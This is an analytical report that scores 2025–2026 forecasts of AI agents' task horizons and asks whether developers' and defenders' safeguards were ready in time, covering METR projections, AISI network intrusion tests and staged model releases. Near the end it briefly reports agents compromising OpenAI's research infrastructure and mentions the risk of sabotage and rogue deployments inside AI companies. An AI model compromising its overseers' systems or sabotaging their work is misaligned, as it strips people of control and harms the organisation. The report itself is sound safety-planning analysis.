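Some people estimate a new model's horizon from other test results instead of waiting for METR. In February 2026, a forecaster did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster combined results from ten benchmarks into one ability score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and fitted a line relating that score to the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight earlier models. The line put Opus 4.6 far above what other people expected. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published its most flattering scores, and so lowered the Opus estimate. The final estimates were 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

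METR measured a task horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Aigazine reports roughly 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The estimates were off by half a doubling or less, but they made two quite different models look almost equal. They also depended heavily on which scores were available. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results, adding those results to the calculation was enough to raise the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex above the one for Opus 4.6.

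Such an estimate can show whether a new model might be close to a threshold, but it is less reliable for models further from those used to fit the line. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which came from a similar conversion, was nearly two doublings too high.

### METR's six-month projection

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected a worst case for the task horizons of OpenAI's next models and used it to judge their risk. METR repeatedly resampled its data to get plausible ranges for the current horizon and its growth rate. It then projected each combination forward, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had models this capable internally before releasing them. The worst case for each date was the 97.5th percentile of these projections. For April 2026, it was a task horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes.

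GPT-5.3-Codex, released that winter, had about half that horizon. GPT-5.5 would have been the hardest test of the projection because it had far exceeded AISI's cyber trend, but it still had no measured horizon after METR's May update.

Other developers' models came closer to the limit. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, and in May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, the length at which METR's suite became unreliable. That is above METR's worst case, but it might not be on the older suite METR used for the projection. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had longer horizons on the newer suite, and raising the worst case by as much gives 15 to 21 hours. METR also projected only OpenAI's models, while a company whose staff can choose agents from any developer needs a projection for the best models from all developers.

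### The forecasts scored

The table uses 50% horizons unless it gives another success rate. For forecasts without a comparable arrival date, the last column converts doublings to months, at 3.6 months per doubling. The first row, from CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, compares o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's original seven-month doubling trend.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error in doublings | Error in months |
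|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, from CivAI | Four models of 2025 on the trend line | All four ahead of it | 0.1 to 0.4 too low | 1 to 3 too late |
| Very fast growth in 2025, from ryan_greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 to 3.6 hours | 1.2 to 1.8 too high | 5.5 too early |
| AI 2027 curve, at 80% | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 30 to 46 minutes | 2.4 to 3 too high | About 8 too early |
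| GPT-5.3-Codex from other benchmarks | 8.25 hours | 6.5 hours | 0.3 too high | 1.2 too early |
| Opus 4.6 from other benchmarks | 8.7 hours | 12 hours | 0.5 too low | 1.7 too late |
| METR's worst case for OpenAI | At most 13.4 hours by April 2026 | 6.5 hours, with GPT-5.5 unmeasured | Limit held | Limit held |
| Naam's conversion, at 80% | 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026 | About 7 hours | 1.9 too high | 7 too early |
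| Cotra, January | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours so far | 0.7 too low | 2.7 too late |
| Cotra, March | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours so far | At least 1.3 too high | At least 4.8 too early |
| 196-day trend | 40 hours in June 2027 | By October 2026 | At least 1.2 too low | At least 7.5 too late |
| 131-day trend | 40 hours in December 2026 | By October 2026 | At least 0.3 too low | At least 1.3 too late |
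| 89-day trend | 40 hours in August 2026 | By October 2026 | At most 0.9 too high | At most 2.7 too early |

The eight-month figure for the AI 2027 curve is a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best agents would have reached four hours around August.

Whether a forecast was too slow or too fast depended on how people made it. The long-run trend was too slow in all three rows that relied on it, counting Cotra's January forecast. Forecasts of growth well above the recent rate were too fast. The doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were more accurate than either, although METR had estimated them from only a handful of models.

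For an organization that wants to be ready on time, the long-run 196-day trend is the bigger risk. It would have left the organization unprotected for more than seven months, while a forecast that is too fast means paying for a safeguard some months early.

Five rows depend on the estimate of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so they are not independent tests. A 2.3-fold error, which ErnestScribbler found possible, would change all five scores. If Astra's true horizon is 80 hours, Cotra's January median was 1.7 doublings too low and the March guess was nearly right. If it is 20 hours, the January median was slightly too high. Of the forecasts in the table, only the AI 2027 curve has an error clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty.

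### Cyber capabilities in 2026

AISI's simulated company networks are a more direct test of timing, because many safeguards are meant to prevent network break-ins. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, AISI reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest network in every completed run. That network was hardened and had no planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

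In the tests, OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target.

Still, agents went from beating the weakest network to beating the hardest in about eight months. At AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the cyber horizon would have grown a little more than threefold in that time. Someone who knew only that trend would probably not have expected agents to beat every network so soon.

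GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the hardest network, but the next major OpenAI model succeeded every time. On GPT-5's curve, raising the success rate from 5% to 95% takes about ten doublings of the time horizon. However, a model's repeated attempts at a single task tend to have the same result, so success on that task can go from rare to routine within one generation of models. An organization protecting one network may therefore get much less warning than a horizon chart suggests.

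Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A defender who had timed a nine-month project to finish when the trend was expected to reach Mythos Preview's level would have been only two months into the work when the model arrived.

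### Whether the protections were ready

AI developers had their safeguards ready mostly because they could hold their models back. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so they could secure their software first. In June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave Anthropic about two months to prepare those safeguards.

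*ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* reports that in November 2025 the model prompted OpenAI to prepare for the High level in cybersecurity before that threshold was reached. OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology and could reuse the safeguards it had built for GPT-5. About a year later, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, one level above High. A company that waits to reach one level before preparing for the next may therefore have less than a year to build safeguards that have to work during development.

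The software that attackers target was not ready. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of those its AI had found. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. That share may be too low, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, but even several times as many fixes would leave most of the flaws open.

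Defenders also have less time than the restrictions on closed models suggest. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. On that estimate, anyone could have had a model with roughly Mythos Preview's abilities, without the developer's safeguards, by about November. Open-weight models as capable as GPT-6 Astra would follow by spring 2027. A company that needs more than six months to secure its network against such models should already have started.

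### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set a goal, rather than a forecast, of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and says it met that goal on time. This is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it seems, because OpenAI could shift staff and computing power toward the goal and decide what counted as meeting it. Under a stricter definition, such as finishing day-long tasks without human direction, it would probably have missed the goal.

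Agents can do damage before they are good enough to meet a company's capability goal. Two months before a deadline OpenAI had set for itself, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. At least one internal safeguard was late, even though a dated goal should make safeguards easier to plan by telling the company when to expect the new capability.

### Whether a horizon forecast has set the date for a safeguard

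METR's projection for OpenAI comes closest to using a forecast to decide when to build a safeguard, but METR used it instead to argue that the next six months posed little risk. The argument also relied on safeguards that METR did not verify. OpenAI said that it did not depend on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work and did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR also noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

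METR had also left sabotage inside AI companies out of its assessment, partly because a convincing assessment of it might require working much more closely with the developer. The horizon forecast held for the models METR had measured, but a company that took it as evidence of safety in general would have missed the risk of small rogue deployments, which METR considered plausible by the following spring.

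As with customers, no published case appears to show an AI company calculating a date from the horizon trend and starting to build a safeguard because of it. Anthropic tied a security standard to tasks of two to eight hours, but activated it mainly because of the risk of chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI prepared for the High cyber level before its models had that capability, but its published account does not base the timing on a horizon forecast. The scores above show how accurate such dates would have been, but nobody has yet shown that organizations that plan by them are more likely to have safeguards ready on time.
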